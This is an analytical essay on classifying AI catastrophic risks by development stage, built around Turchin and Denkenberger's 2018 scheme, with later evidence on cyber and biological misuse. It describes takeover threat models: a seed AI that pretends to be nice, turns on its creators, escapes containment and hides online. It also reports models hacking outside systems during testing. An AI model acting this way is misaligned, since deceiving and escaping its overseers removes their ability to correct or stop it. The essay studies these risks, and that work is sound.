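# Classifying AI catastrophic risks by the development stage of the AI system

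## The schemes of 2015 to 2018 and the story of AI progress behind them

A classification of AI catastrophic risks by development stage sorts possible disasters by how capable the AI is when they happen. A civilisation might be brought down by a computer virus with a little machine intelligence, by a program that has begun to improve itself and is trying to escape the laboratory, or by a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, that already runs the planet. These disasters would happen through different mechanisms, and different people could prevent them.

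The most detailed scheme of this kind comes from *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Alexey Turchin of the Science for Life Extension Foundation and David Denkenberger of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. They gathered several dozen scenarios and argued that a different type of catastrophe dominates at each level of AI power. They thought the range of risks was much wider than public debate reflected, since it had centered on unemployment and the "paperclip maximizer", a superintelligence that uses up the world, people included, in pursuit of some arbitrary goal.

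Ordering catastrophes by stage requires an account of what the stages are and which comes first. Turchin and Denkenberger took theirs from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and the middle of their scheme is hard to understand without it.

### The baseline story

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the root idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. They would then find further improvements and quickly become far more intelligent than humans, a process Good called an intelligence explosion.

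Turchin and Denkenberger used the version of the idea that Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, set out in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. It depends on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, each round building on the last. An AI that becomes smarter also becomes better at writing AI, so it can rewrite its own cognitive functions, and the rewritten version is better at writing AI again. Yudkowsky concluded that intelligence could leap upwards once an AI had passed "some threshold of criticality". *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* quotes this passage but argues that the explosion has already begun.

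The term "criticality" comes from nuclear physics. In a chain reaction, each fission sets off an average of k further fissions. If each improvement to an AI likewise leads to k further improvements of the same size, then with k at 0.5, one improvement produces a total of two (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on) and the process dies out. With k at 0.9, the total is ten. If k is above 1, each round is larger than the one before and the total grows without limit. A small increase in k, from just under 1 to just over it, therefore turns a modest gain into a runaway one, and people watching the early rounds might not notice whether k was above or below 1.

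Turchin himself had doubts about the comparison. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement* restates the threshold story but adds that self-improvement is more complex than fission. For example, there is no obvious reason why k should stay the same from round to round. The scheme still keeps the threshold, because the start of self-improvement divides its first level from its second.

Bostrom, a philosopher, described what could happen between the threshold and the end in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a guide for a reading group on the book, sets out his takeover scenario in four phases. Researchers first make a "seed AI", which becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself. It then becomes the main source of its own improvement. In the third phase it prepares in secret, making a long-term plan, pretending to be nice, and escaping from human control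 if it needs to. Finally it carries out the plan openly, perhaps starting by killing the humans so that they can't oppose it.

The same chapter of Bostrom's book lists six "superpowers" that would matter for such a takeover: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The AI need not start with all six, because a system in a laboratory that is strong at AI research but weak in other areas could use its research ability to develop the skills it lacks, such as social skills.

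The story ends with a singleton, a single decision-maker with effective control of the world. In Turchin and Denkenberger's summary, AI power grows steadily until one system reaches the threshold of self-improvement, quickly outperforms the others by many orders of magnitude, and becomes a global government. The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called takeoff, "hard" if fast and "soft" if slow. Turchin and Denkenberger remarked that most people in AI safety assumed a hard takeoff and therefore expected only one AI to remain afterward.

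Yudkowsky offered the story as a judgement. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence more likely than not, but wrote that he could not calculate the odds from any confirmed theory. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) covers the dispute at book length. In it, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that one self-improving project would suddenly pull ahead of all the rest. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the link from intelligence to power in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom had pointed out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase that came before humans had brought no such power. He accepted that a supercomputer might be to us as a man is to a mouse, but said it might also be as an elephant is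 to a mouse.

These objections weaken some parts of a scheme built on the story more than others. If Hanson is right, several systems improve together, and the scenario of one new AI hiding from a world that has nothing like it becomes hard to defend. Superintelligence might also arrive without leading to a singleton, if Davis is right. Neither objection affects the catastrophes at the bottom of the scale, which require no self-improvement. Turchin and Denkenberger had already conceded part of this, writing that other scenarios were possible depending on the number of AIs, how far they collaborate and how fast they improve. They presented their timeline as a baseline for comparison, but all their stages are named after episodes in that baseline.

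### From the 2015 map to the 2018 paper

The scheme began as a diagram that Turchin showed, in Russian, at a Moscow meetup in June 2015. The meetup was held by readers of LessWrong, a discussion site where much early writing on AI risk appeared, and Turchin had posted an English version there by late July. *A Map* (Turchin, 2015) already contained the full sequence of stages. AI could cause human extinction before it starts to improve itself, while it uses various means to break out of its initial confinement during takeoff, or after it has taken over the world and begun to carry out its goals. Those goals might be plainly unfriendly, or friendly but flawed. AI could also halt at a late stage, for technical or "philosophical" reasons.

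He credited most of the ideas to Yudkowsky's chapter, the eighth chapter of *Superintelligence*, the blog of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a Russian-language blog called hitthelimit, and he added some of his own. He described the map as a draft.

One argument in Turchin's accompanying post shows how ordering the stages is supposed to help. It seems reasonable to suppose that an AI would acquire a malicious goal before it began improving itself. There would then be a short period in which it had the goal but could not yet hide it effectively, and people could use that period to protect themselves. Turchin credited this reasoning to Goertzel but objected that many goals are harmless on a small scale and dangerous only on a large one. A thousand paperclips are good, a trillion are useless, and 10 to the power of 30 are a threat to human existence. In the early stage, there might therefore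 be no bad goal to see. The objection seems to me stronger than the original argument, and it counts against any hope that each stage will give adequate warning of the next.

The paper appeared online in *AI & Society* on 3 May 2018 and in print in 2020, so some bibliographies give the later year. The manuscripts that the two authors posted have the same wording from the abstract to the main table, and the published abstract differs from theirs only in punctuation.

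Turchin and Denkenberger named one element as new, the stage of "young AI", in which an AI is slightly above human level and already improving itself, but is neither superintelligent nor all-powerful and must fight for its own survival. The idea was only partly new, because the 2015 map already had a place for failures during takeoff, but they gave a reason to treat the period as a stage in its own right. A young AI is weak compared with what it will become, and it is short of time, since its owners may switch it off and rivals may overtake it. They argued that a paperclip maximizer and a benevolent AI would therefore behave in almost the same way at this stage, because neither would yet have had the time or resources to act on its final goal. If so, the catastrophes of this period depend little on the AI's final goal, whereas those caused by a superintelligence in power depend on it heavily.

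The paper also sorts each risk on a second axis, by whose agency is behind it, and uses a survey of AI researchers to give rough dates for some of the stages. A less prominent change is the greater weight given to the bottom of the scale, AI that has not begun to improve itself. In 2015 Turchin called extinction from such AI "unlikely", though he could envision several ways for it to happen. Three years later he and Denkenberger gave it the longest part of the paper, and in their conclusion they called its neglect by both camps in the public debate especially worrying.

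They acknowledged that theirs was not the first list of AI disasters. In 2003, Yudkowsky had drawn up a humorous table of the ways a friendly AI could fail. In 2015, Roman Yampolskiy had divided the pathways to dangerous AI partly by whether the danger arises before or after deployment. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum had proposed fault trees, which combine the ways a system can fail with the ways the protections around it can fail.

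### What the paper counts, and why it counts so much

Turchin and Denkenberger used "catastrophe" to mean human extinction or the end of civilisation. This is stricter than the common use of "global catastrophic risk", which would include a disaster that killed ten million people. They set aside the wider class of existential risks, which includes drastic damage to humanity's future potential short of extinction, and "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. They also excluded accidents with self-driving cars, technological unemployment, the distortion of human values, suffering inside computer simulations, and the death of alien civilisations through our actions.

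The boundary is not strict. The paper's table includes unemployment, and the text explains that when human labour loses its value, people lose their place in the world, much as a species dwindles when competitors take over its niche. The paper therefore counts job losses as a first step towards the disappearance of humans but not as an ordinary economic harm, which is defensible. It also includes an AI that makes people happier and more alike at the cost of their individuality, and it is harder to see why that belongs in a list of extinctions.

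The paper gives two reasons for making the list so long. The first is that nobody can know the future directly, but one can map it by writing down all the ways it might go. The second comes from Bayesian reasoning, which spreads probability over a set of hypotheses and shifts it as evidence comes in. A hypothesis missing from the set never receives any probability, whatever the evidence, so the set has to cover the full range of possibilities before any evidence is weighed.

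Their other reason was more sociological. They wrote that many AI risks are "orphaned", meaning that someone has mentioned them in the literature but current scientific discussion leaves them out. Some are left out because other risks are more fashionable, and others because of conflict between opposing groups of researchers. They did not label particular entries as orphaned, though they drew on material as old as Herman Kahn's doomsday machine of 1959 and Stanisław Lem's writing of the 1960s. They also singled out three underexplored areas: viruses built on narrow AI, wars between AIs, and the halting of an AI at a late stage.

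I find the idea of orphaned risks useful, but it leaves out the best reason for a risk to drop out of discussion, which is that somebody looked into it and found little there. Turchin and Denkenberger wanted to be "unbiased and inclusive", and their list includes risks they rated low. They thought a swarm of small killer drones was unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by itself, and they called late-stage halting a low-probability event. They left the relative probability of each risk to future work. They also expected the list to be missing some of the most serious risks, and they deliberately withheld certain items to avoid giving terrorists ideas.

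The paper concluded from the length of its list that AI safety has no one simple solution, but the number of scenarios doesn't support this, because anyone can split one scenario into three, and a single remedy might deal with all three. A better argument elsewhere in the paper is that narrow AI depends mainly on the humans who use it, so methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably do nothing to control narrow AI. If remedies for one level of AI don't work at another, that is a practical reason to sort risks by level, however many scenarios each level contains.

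### The three levels

The timeline has three levels and eight sublevels. Turchin and Denkenberger noted that some scenarios could skip some steps within young AI.

| Level | Sublevel | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Current narrow AI | Does not improve itself; plays games, drives cars |
| | "Robotic brains" | Have some natural language and other abilities; may take the form of self-driving cars, military drones or home robots |
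| Young AI | Seed AI | Is in the earliest stages of self-improvement, probably with human help; near human level |
| | Treacherous turn | The moment when the AI rebels against its creators |
| | Jailed AI | Has rebelled but has not yet escaped its creators' control |
| | Hidden AI | Has escaped into the internet but lacks the power to take over the Earth |
| Mature AI | Singleton AI | Has taken over the Earth |
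| | Galactic AI | The long-term result, an AI that spreads through space |

The paper's main table has "human-level AI" in the row where this list has seed AI. The labels are close, since the paper puts a seed AI's intelligence near the human level. They still differ, because a system could match people at most tasks and have no part in its own improvement.

The middle rows resemble Bostrom's takeover scenario, but with the treacherous turn moved earlier. In Bostrom's version, the AI feigns cooperation while it prepares and reveals its intentions only when it is ready to act. Turchin and Denkenberger place the turn before the escape, so for a time the AI has turned against its creators but is still under their control. This is the jailed AI stage, and it allows for a kind of catastrophe that Bostrom's scenario leaves out, one that the AI arranges in order to escape. Elsewhere in the paper,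 they allow that an AI might instead collaborate with its owners until it is a full-grown superintelligence and only then turn.

Halting, which means that an AI ceases to act and whatever it runs either stops or continues unsupervised, is the last part of the mature level, a way for an AI that has already won to fail. The table lists the "AI halting problem" in the singleton row and "late-stage philosophical problems" in the galactic row, both under mature AI. Halting can look like a fourth level because the abstract mentions it after the three numbered stages and the text gives it two sections, one on technical faults and one on philosophical problems. The authors also saw some risk of halting earlier on, because an AI that rewrites its own source code has to stop the running version before it can start the new one.

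## What counts as a development stage

The rows of Turchin and Denkenberger's timeline do not all describe the same kind of thing. Seed AI is a level of ability, while the treacherous turn is an event. A jailed AI and a hidden AI could be one program with the same skills, before and after an escape. Their table also dates some of the rows, with "now" for narrow AI and 2100 for singleton AI. They included dates because they thought an AI's power "correlates with time", so knowing a risk's level would give people a rough idea of how long they had to prepare.

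A "stage" can be a level of capability, a phase in the life of one system (being built or in use) or a period of calendar time. A risk can come early in one sense and late in another. For example, Turchin and Denkenberger put computer viruses with narrow AI at the bottom of their capability scale, but expected them to do more damage the later they came, because there would be more robots and other hardware to attack.

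### Before and after deployment

The best-known classification by phase is Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). It classifies AI systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and by what made them dangerous: someone's deliberate act, a mistake, the system's surroundings, or the system's own changes to itself. This gives eight categories, and the paper includes examples of each.

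| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Someone with access, even a janitor, sabotages the software | A hacker reverses a sign in the system's objective, and it tries to maximise cancer cases |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system misunderstands a spoken command |
| Environment | People obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly |
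| Independently | A self-improving AI develops goals of its own as it grows | A superhuman AI removes its built-in friendliness as a bias |

Yampolskiy conceded that dangerous properties might enter in both phases and that most problems could go in more than one cell. One of his examples is hard to place. Hackers or campaigners for machine rights help an unsafe AI escape from the laboratory where it is being tested. He listed this under "after deployment", although the AI's makers never intended to deploy it.

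Yampolskiy has the most trouble applying the division in the bottom row. He wrote that the difference between the two phases is "very blurry" for self-improving AI, and that it might make more sense to distinguish the time before such an AI reaches advanced capabilities, meaning more than human intelligence, from the time after. Deployment normally begins when developers finish a version and hand it over, but a system that keeps rewriting itself has no finished version, so he turned to capability instead.

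Turchin and Denkenberger described Yampolskiy's matrix as similar to theirs but with "lower resolution". However, his two phases separate systems in development from systems in use, while their three levels rank systems by capability. A chess program and a superintelligence can each be in either phase, so dividing the phases more finely would not produce the three levels.

Yampolskiy's timing category has since reached a much wider audience through the AI Risk Repository, a database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, names his work as one of two frameworks the database builds on. For the latest published version, *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and had enough information to classify the cause of 1,480. They classified 62% as occurring after deployment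 and 13% as occurring before it. The remaining 25% either spanned both phases or had no clear timing.

These figures reflect which risks people include in their lists, not how often harm occurs. Slattery and colleagues warn that focusing too much on the period after deployment could hide threats from development itself. They also redefined the category. Yampolskiy recorded when a system becomes dangerous, whereas they record when the risk occurs. Suppose that designers give a trading program a faulty goal and it wrecks a market a year after its release. Yampolskiy's scheme would place this risk in the design phase, but the Repository's definition seems to place it after deployment. This difference may account for some of the 62%.

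Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the phases are a simplification, since developers now deploy, monitor, retrain and update models in continuous cycles. Events in 2026 also showed that the line between development and deployment is unclear. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) recounts disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organisations' computers during testing. Testing usually counts as part of development, yet these systems were already affecting outsiders. The word "deployment" covers both releasing a system to users and letting it act on the world, and the second can happen without the first.

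In early 2024, Clare published a model that extends the sequence beyond deployment. Clare links training to misalignment, deployment to misuse, and diffusion through society to systemic risks, such as whole industries running too fast for people to oversee. Competitive pressure makes all of these risks more likely. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, found the division useful but objected that it treats the risks as arriving in sequence. Clare had already conceded that catastrophic misuse could come before catastrophic misalignment if less powerful systems were enough to do the harm.

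Diffusion is a useful addition, though it describes a society rather than the life of any one system. It may also happen at a different speed from development. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities will. If they are right, a model's systemic risks could appear years after its developers have replaced it.

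### Near-term and long-term

People who sort AI risks by date usually call them "near-term" or "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how researchers used these words and found four different things mixed together:

- capability, or how advanced the AI is
- impact, or how far in the future its effects fall
- certainty, or how well people understand the issue
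- extremity, or how large the effects are

Time and AI capability are both matters of degree, and a single definition may switch between them. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a definition by Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, in which near-term issues are those that society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues are those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. This definition switches from a date to a level of capability.

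This confusion has led people to talk past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten human existence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two sides really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

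The two labels also leave out some combinations. Present-day algorithms might entrench injustices for generations, which would be a long-term effect of near-term technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their research in roughly this area because they thought others had neglected it.

By this standard, Turchin and Denkenberger's scheme does fairly well. It covers only the most extreme catastrophes, so a low level of capability does not imply low stakes, and it treats probability separately. But it does not separate capability from date. Its lowest sublevel is "current" narrow AI, which, read literally, covers very different systems in 2026 than it did in 2018.

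It is also somewhat unclear whether the stage depends on the capability of the AI that causes the catastrophe or of the most advanced AI at the time. These will often differ, because old and weak systems remain in use after stronger ones appear. If someone releases a narrow AI virus in a world that already has superintelligence, the virus belongs to the first level but the period belongs to the third. The difference matters for defence, since people in that world might have a far stronger AI to help them stop the virus.

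### Whether capability forms a single ladder

Even if "stage" refers only to capability, the scheme needs a way to compare how capable two AIs are. In his separate work on self-improvement, Turchin gave a strong argument against a simple ranking by comparing two systems. One completes ten out of ten tasks at difficulty 100. The other completes nine out of ten at difficulty 110 and fails badly at the tenth. Turchin gave both an average of 100, although the second scores 99 if the failure counts as zero. The steady system would be better at driving a car, while the erratic one would be more useful in scientific research, where the best result matters most.

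He concluded that no single number can measure an AI's intelligence. The right measure is a distribution that gives the probability of success for every possible task. If one system is more likely than another to succeed at every task, it is clearly more capable. If each is better at some tasks, their ranking depends on how the person comparing them weights the tasks.

Suppose system A solves 90% of mathematical problems and 20% of open-ended research problems, while system B solves 60% of both. With equal weights, B has the higher average score, 60 to 55. If mathematics gets 70% of the weight, A leads 69 to 60, although neither system has changed.

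Some single scales are still useful. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures a "time horizon": the time people need for software tasks that an AI completes with 50% probability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated these horizons for 26 AIs on 228 tasks, without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. He found that difficulty was almost flat for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes and rose at a nearly steady rate elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So even on a useful scale, equal steps may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian did not reject time horizons, but recommended reading them alongside charts that show how well they fit the data.

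Turchin also wrote that self-improvement could begin in a system without strong general intelligence if it were unusually good at writing code or at some other narrow kind of optimisation. He thought such a system would be extremely dangerous because it might be unable to model people or understand what they want. It would also be hard to classify under his first two levels, since its abilities would be narrow but it would already be improving itself. Conversely, an AI could have wide abilities without improving itself.

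### Capability and autonomy

The upper stages also assume that a more capable AI acts more independently. Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that AI "gradually becomes an agent". Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose how much autonomy to give a system, whatever its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) is designed to work without its user's involvement.

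Their five levels correspond to five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that capability need not vary between levels, they imagine a user asking an agent with a fixed model and fixed tools to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarises documents on request. A consultant gives advice when the agent asks for it, but the agent plans and does the research. An observer leaves the agent to work almost entirely alone. A simple agent that runs calculations unattended in the background has much more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every action.

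Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned a similar distinction into a procedure at the oil company ExxonMobil. They first assess what an agent can do, which sets an upper limit on its autonomy. They then decide how much of that autonomy to allow, based on the risk, who will be accountable, and whether people could undo the agent's actions. For example, a change to a code repository is usually reversible, but a command to a chemical plant may not be. When they applied the procedure to a data-engineering agent the company already used, they rated its capability as high but deliberately gave it a lower level of permission.

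Both frameworks help to explain Turchin and Denkenberger's middle stages. A jailed AI may be as capable as a hidden AI, but its owners still control what it does, while the hidden AI has taken autonomy that nobody gave it. Developers can choose how much autonomy to give a system, but the choice matters only while people can enforce it. A weak system will stay within its permissions if its developers build the restrictions competently, but a system that is better at finding security flaws than its developers are at fixing them may not. Capability and autonomy are therefore easy to separate in most of today's products but harder to separate in the cases that the young AI stage describes.

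### Where the models of late 2026 fall

The leading models of late 2026 can prove major mathematical theorems. Taylor mentions new results from an OpenAI system, with proofs that others could check. The models have also become useful in AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

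Two months later, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. This is compatible with the earlier report, since an AI may succeed at some tasks that last for days and still fail at more than half of these shorter ones. Turchin described this kind of uneven distribution.

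The models do worse when a task calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plausible reason is that much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

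A model's exact position is becoming harder to find. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Turchin had expected this, arguing that once an AI passes human performance, it starts to work on unsolved problems whose difficulty nobody knows.

These models do not fit neatly into any row of the 2018 timeline. Their abilities are too broad for narrow AI. They resemble seed AI in one respect, because they help to build their successors, and Turchin and Denkenberger expected the earliest self-improvement to have human help. But people at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. "Near human level" is no more helpful as a test, because the models are much better than most people at proving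 theorems but worse at designing a useful evaluation.

The answer also depends on what counts as the system that improves itself. Turchin suggested that one could treat an AI and the people working on it as a single self-improving unit, and gave Google as his main example. On that view, the boundary had already been crossed when he wrote.

A boundary makes more sense if it refers to something specific an AI can do, rather than its general level. The line between narrow and young AI could be the point at which an AI can carry out every step of improving its successor without people, including choosing what to try. However good they are at mathematics, the models of late 2026 have not reached that point, because they are limited by the weakest of the necessary abilities. An AI virus needs fewer and different abilities. It has to find security flaws and deceive people, but it doesn't need research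 judgement.

When stages are defined this way, their order is only partly fixed. An AI can't take over the world after escaping from a laboratory unless it is able to escape, so the escape stage must come first. But the ability to cause a disastrous cyberattack and the ability to improve itself could come in either order, depending on how the technology develops.

A useful boundary would also specify how reliable the ability has to be, since occasional success may be enough for some tasks but not for others. An attacker who has a 10% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and can try again freely, has about a 65% chance of succeeding within ten attempts if each is independent. An escaped AI has to avoid detection every week, so a 90% chance of doing so each week gives it only about a 35% chance of remaining hidden for ten weeks.

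## Narrow AI: catastrophes that need no self-improvement

Turchin and Denkenberger argued that narrow AI becomes dangerous when it is superhuman at something harmful, such as finding security flaws or writing messages that fool people. A program that is only superhuman at chess threatens nobody. A program with a harmful skill could bring down a civilisation if it reached enough machines, even if it lacked general intelligence and could not improve itself.

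They thought the danger depended on how many machines the AI could affect and how much harm each machine could do. Malware in household thermostats would have to spread enormously to threaten a civilisation, but malware in the control systems of nuclear weapons, which might be no more sophisticated, would need to reach only a few. *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (Turchin, 2021) later defined "Dangerous AI" solely by whether it can cause a global catastrophe. Such an AI might or might not have general intelligence, and its ability to improve itself was not critical to the definition.

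Methods for controlling a superintelligence would not carry over to narrow AI, and weapons are the clearest example. Alignment research tries to make an AI's goals match human values, so it deals with AI that pursues the wrong goals. But a narrow AI built as a weapon may do exactly what its operator wants, and making it more obedient would only make it a more reliable weapon. Prevention therefore has to deal with the people who build and aim the system, and with the owners of the machines it could attack.

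### Malware that adapts

In the scenario that Turchin and Denkenberger discuss at most length, someone writes a computer virus with a little machine intelligence. A state might write it to damage an enemy's infrastructure. The virus can model its surroundings, use some human language and adapt to many kinds of hardware, so it spreads by exploiting technical flaws and by tricking people. It then spreads beyond its intended target, perhaps by accident. Infected robots or vehicles might attack people directly. Otherwise, the harm comes from computers stopping, since power, transport and food production increasingly depend on them.

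Turchin and Denkenberger did not expect most such attacks to end in extinction. They wrote that a virus confined to one area, such as military systems, civilian infrastructure or biotechnology, would probably not kill everyone. For a global catastrophe, the malware would need much wider reach. This might happen if many AI viruses appeared at almost the same time, which they called a "multi-pandemic", or if a single virus could infect nearly every computerised system. Someone would also have to program the malware for maximum damage, as a military might.

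The danger from AI viruses also depends on how quickly they emerge. If they improve gradually, antivirus companies can prepare for them and people can switch off the most vulnerable systems. A sudden breakthrough or a synchronised surprise attack would leave no time for either.

By late 2026 attackers had much of the technology in this scenario. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software, originally designed to test defences, that lets AI agents carry out an intrusion. Many combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC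 thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents were also easy to detect, although future versions might be stealthier.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes some of these operations, in which attackers used Anthropic's models. In one, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. This resembles the adaptive virus of 2018, except that the intelligence was in the attackers' own system rather than in the virus. Another group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Across the cases, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

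The attacks were not novel, but this is only partly reassuring because Turchin and Denkenberger's scenario doesn't require a new kind of attack. A virus that exploited thousands of old flaws at once would be enough. Launching the NCSC's annual review, its chief executive, Richard Horne, similarly blamed the growing risk on old vulnerabilities that attackers could now find and exploit on a vast scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Defenders can find these vulnerabilities too. Horne noted that the project behind Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

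The threat may also be changing quickly. A week after its account of the autumn's attacks, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, which had no deliberately planted flaw. This result is compatible with the agency's earlier account, which described what attackers had done rather than what models could do in a test. Defenders can prepare in the time between a model's success in a test and attackers' use of something equally capable. If that time is short, the gradual improvement that Turchin and Denkenberger hoped for will look much more like their sudden breakthrough.

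There is less evidence of attackers intending to cause maximum damage. Anthropic's cases involve spying, theft and extortion, and an extortionist needs victims who can pay. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed and scale but not to change their goals fundamentally. Ordinary crime is therefore unlikely to lead to an extinction-level cyberattack, however capable the tools become. A military weapon that spreads beyond its target is a more plausible source. However, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

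### Help with biological weapons

AI might also help someone design dangerous viruses, which automated equipment could then produce with little human skill. Turchin and Denkenberger worried most about an attacker who released several viruses at once. The viruses would spread by themselves, so the AI would not need to control any weapon or spread through any network.

How likely this is depends partly on "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives people. In 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran an eight-week randomised trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. The two groups' overall success rates on a set of laboratory tasks did not differ significantly. One explanation is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned only by doing the work. If so, better models might not help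 novices much.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the records with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 participants in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them (about 21%) finished the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But the participants' notebooks showed that many had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41%.

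Bad advice from the models explained some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of those mistakes. They acknowledged that participants who went wrong early might have failed at the practical stage anyway. The 29 may also have been the more careful participants, in which case 41% overstates how well the others would have done. The reanalysis is a good reason not to rely on the 2025 result when judging current models, but only a new trial could show how much those models help.

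Official and company assessments in 2026 were also less reassuring than before, though they didn't show that AI had made biological weapons easy to make. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of the UK's domestic security service, that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. The AI Security Institute found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a genetic design task from start to finish. Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models were clearly well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It could no longer give that assurance about its current models, so it restricted their use in many areas of biology. A developer that can't rule out a danger has reason to take precautions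 even without proof that the danger exists.

Anthropic also published five cases in which scientists had used its models for research that could support weapons development. It did not assert that any of them intended harm, and the same kind of research can lead to vaccines. In one case, its safeguards had limited a researcher to its weakest models, and it judged the help those models gave to be mostly clerical. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. The published evidence supports Anthropic's more cautious reading, since it shows risky research and efforts to avoid detection but not a decision to build a weapon. These users also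 differed from the bioterrorists that Turchin and Denkenberger had in mind, because they were trained scientists, some with state support, who already had much of the practical skill that novices lack.

### Drones, nuclear warning and world domination

Military scenarios require the least capable AI, because the weapons already exist or would be cheap to make. Turchin and Denkenberger thought that mass-produced drones with precise AI targeting could become weapons of mass destruction. They expected drone swarms to contribute to a catastrophe mainly by making the world less stable. States might race to build them, as they once did with nuclear weapons, and there would be fewer barriers to using them. An attacker could also use drones anonymously or pose as someone else, so the victim might retaliate against the wrong country. In a separate scenario, a large robotic army attacks people after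 being given a wrong command.

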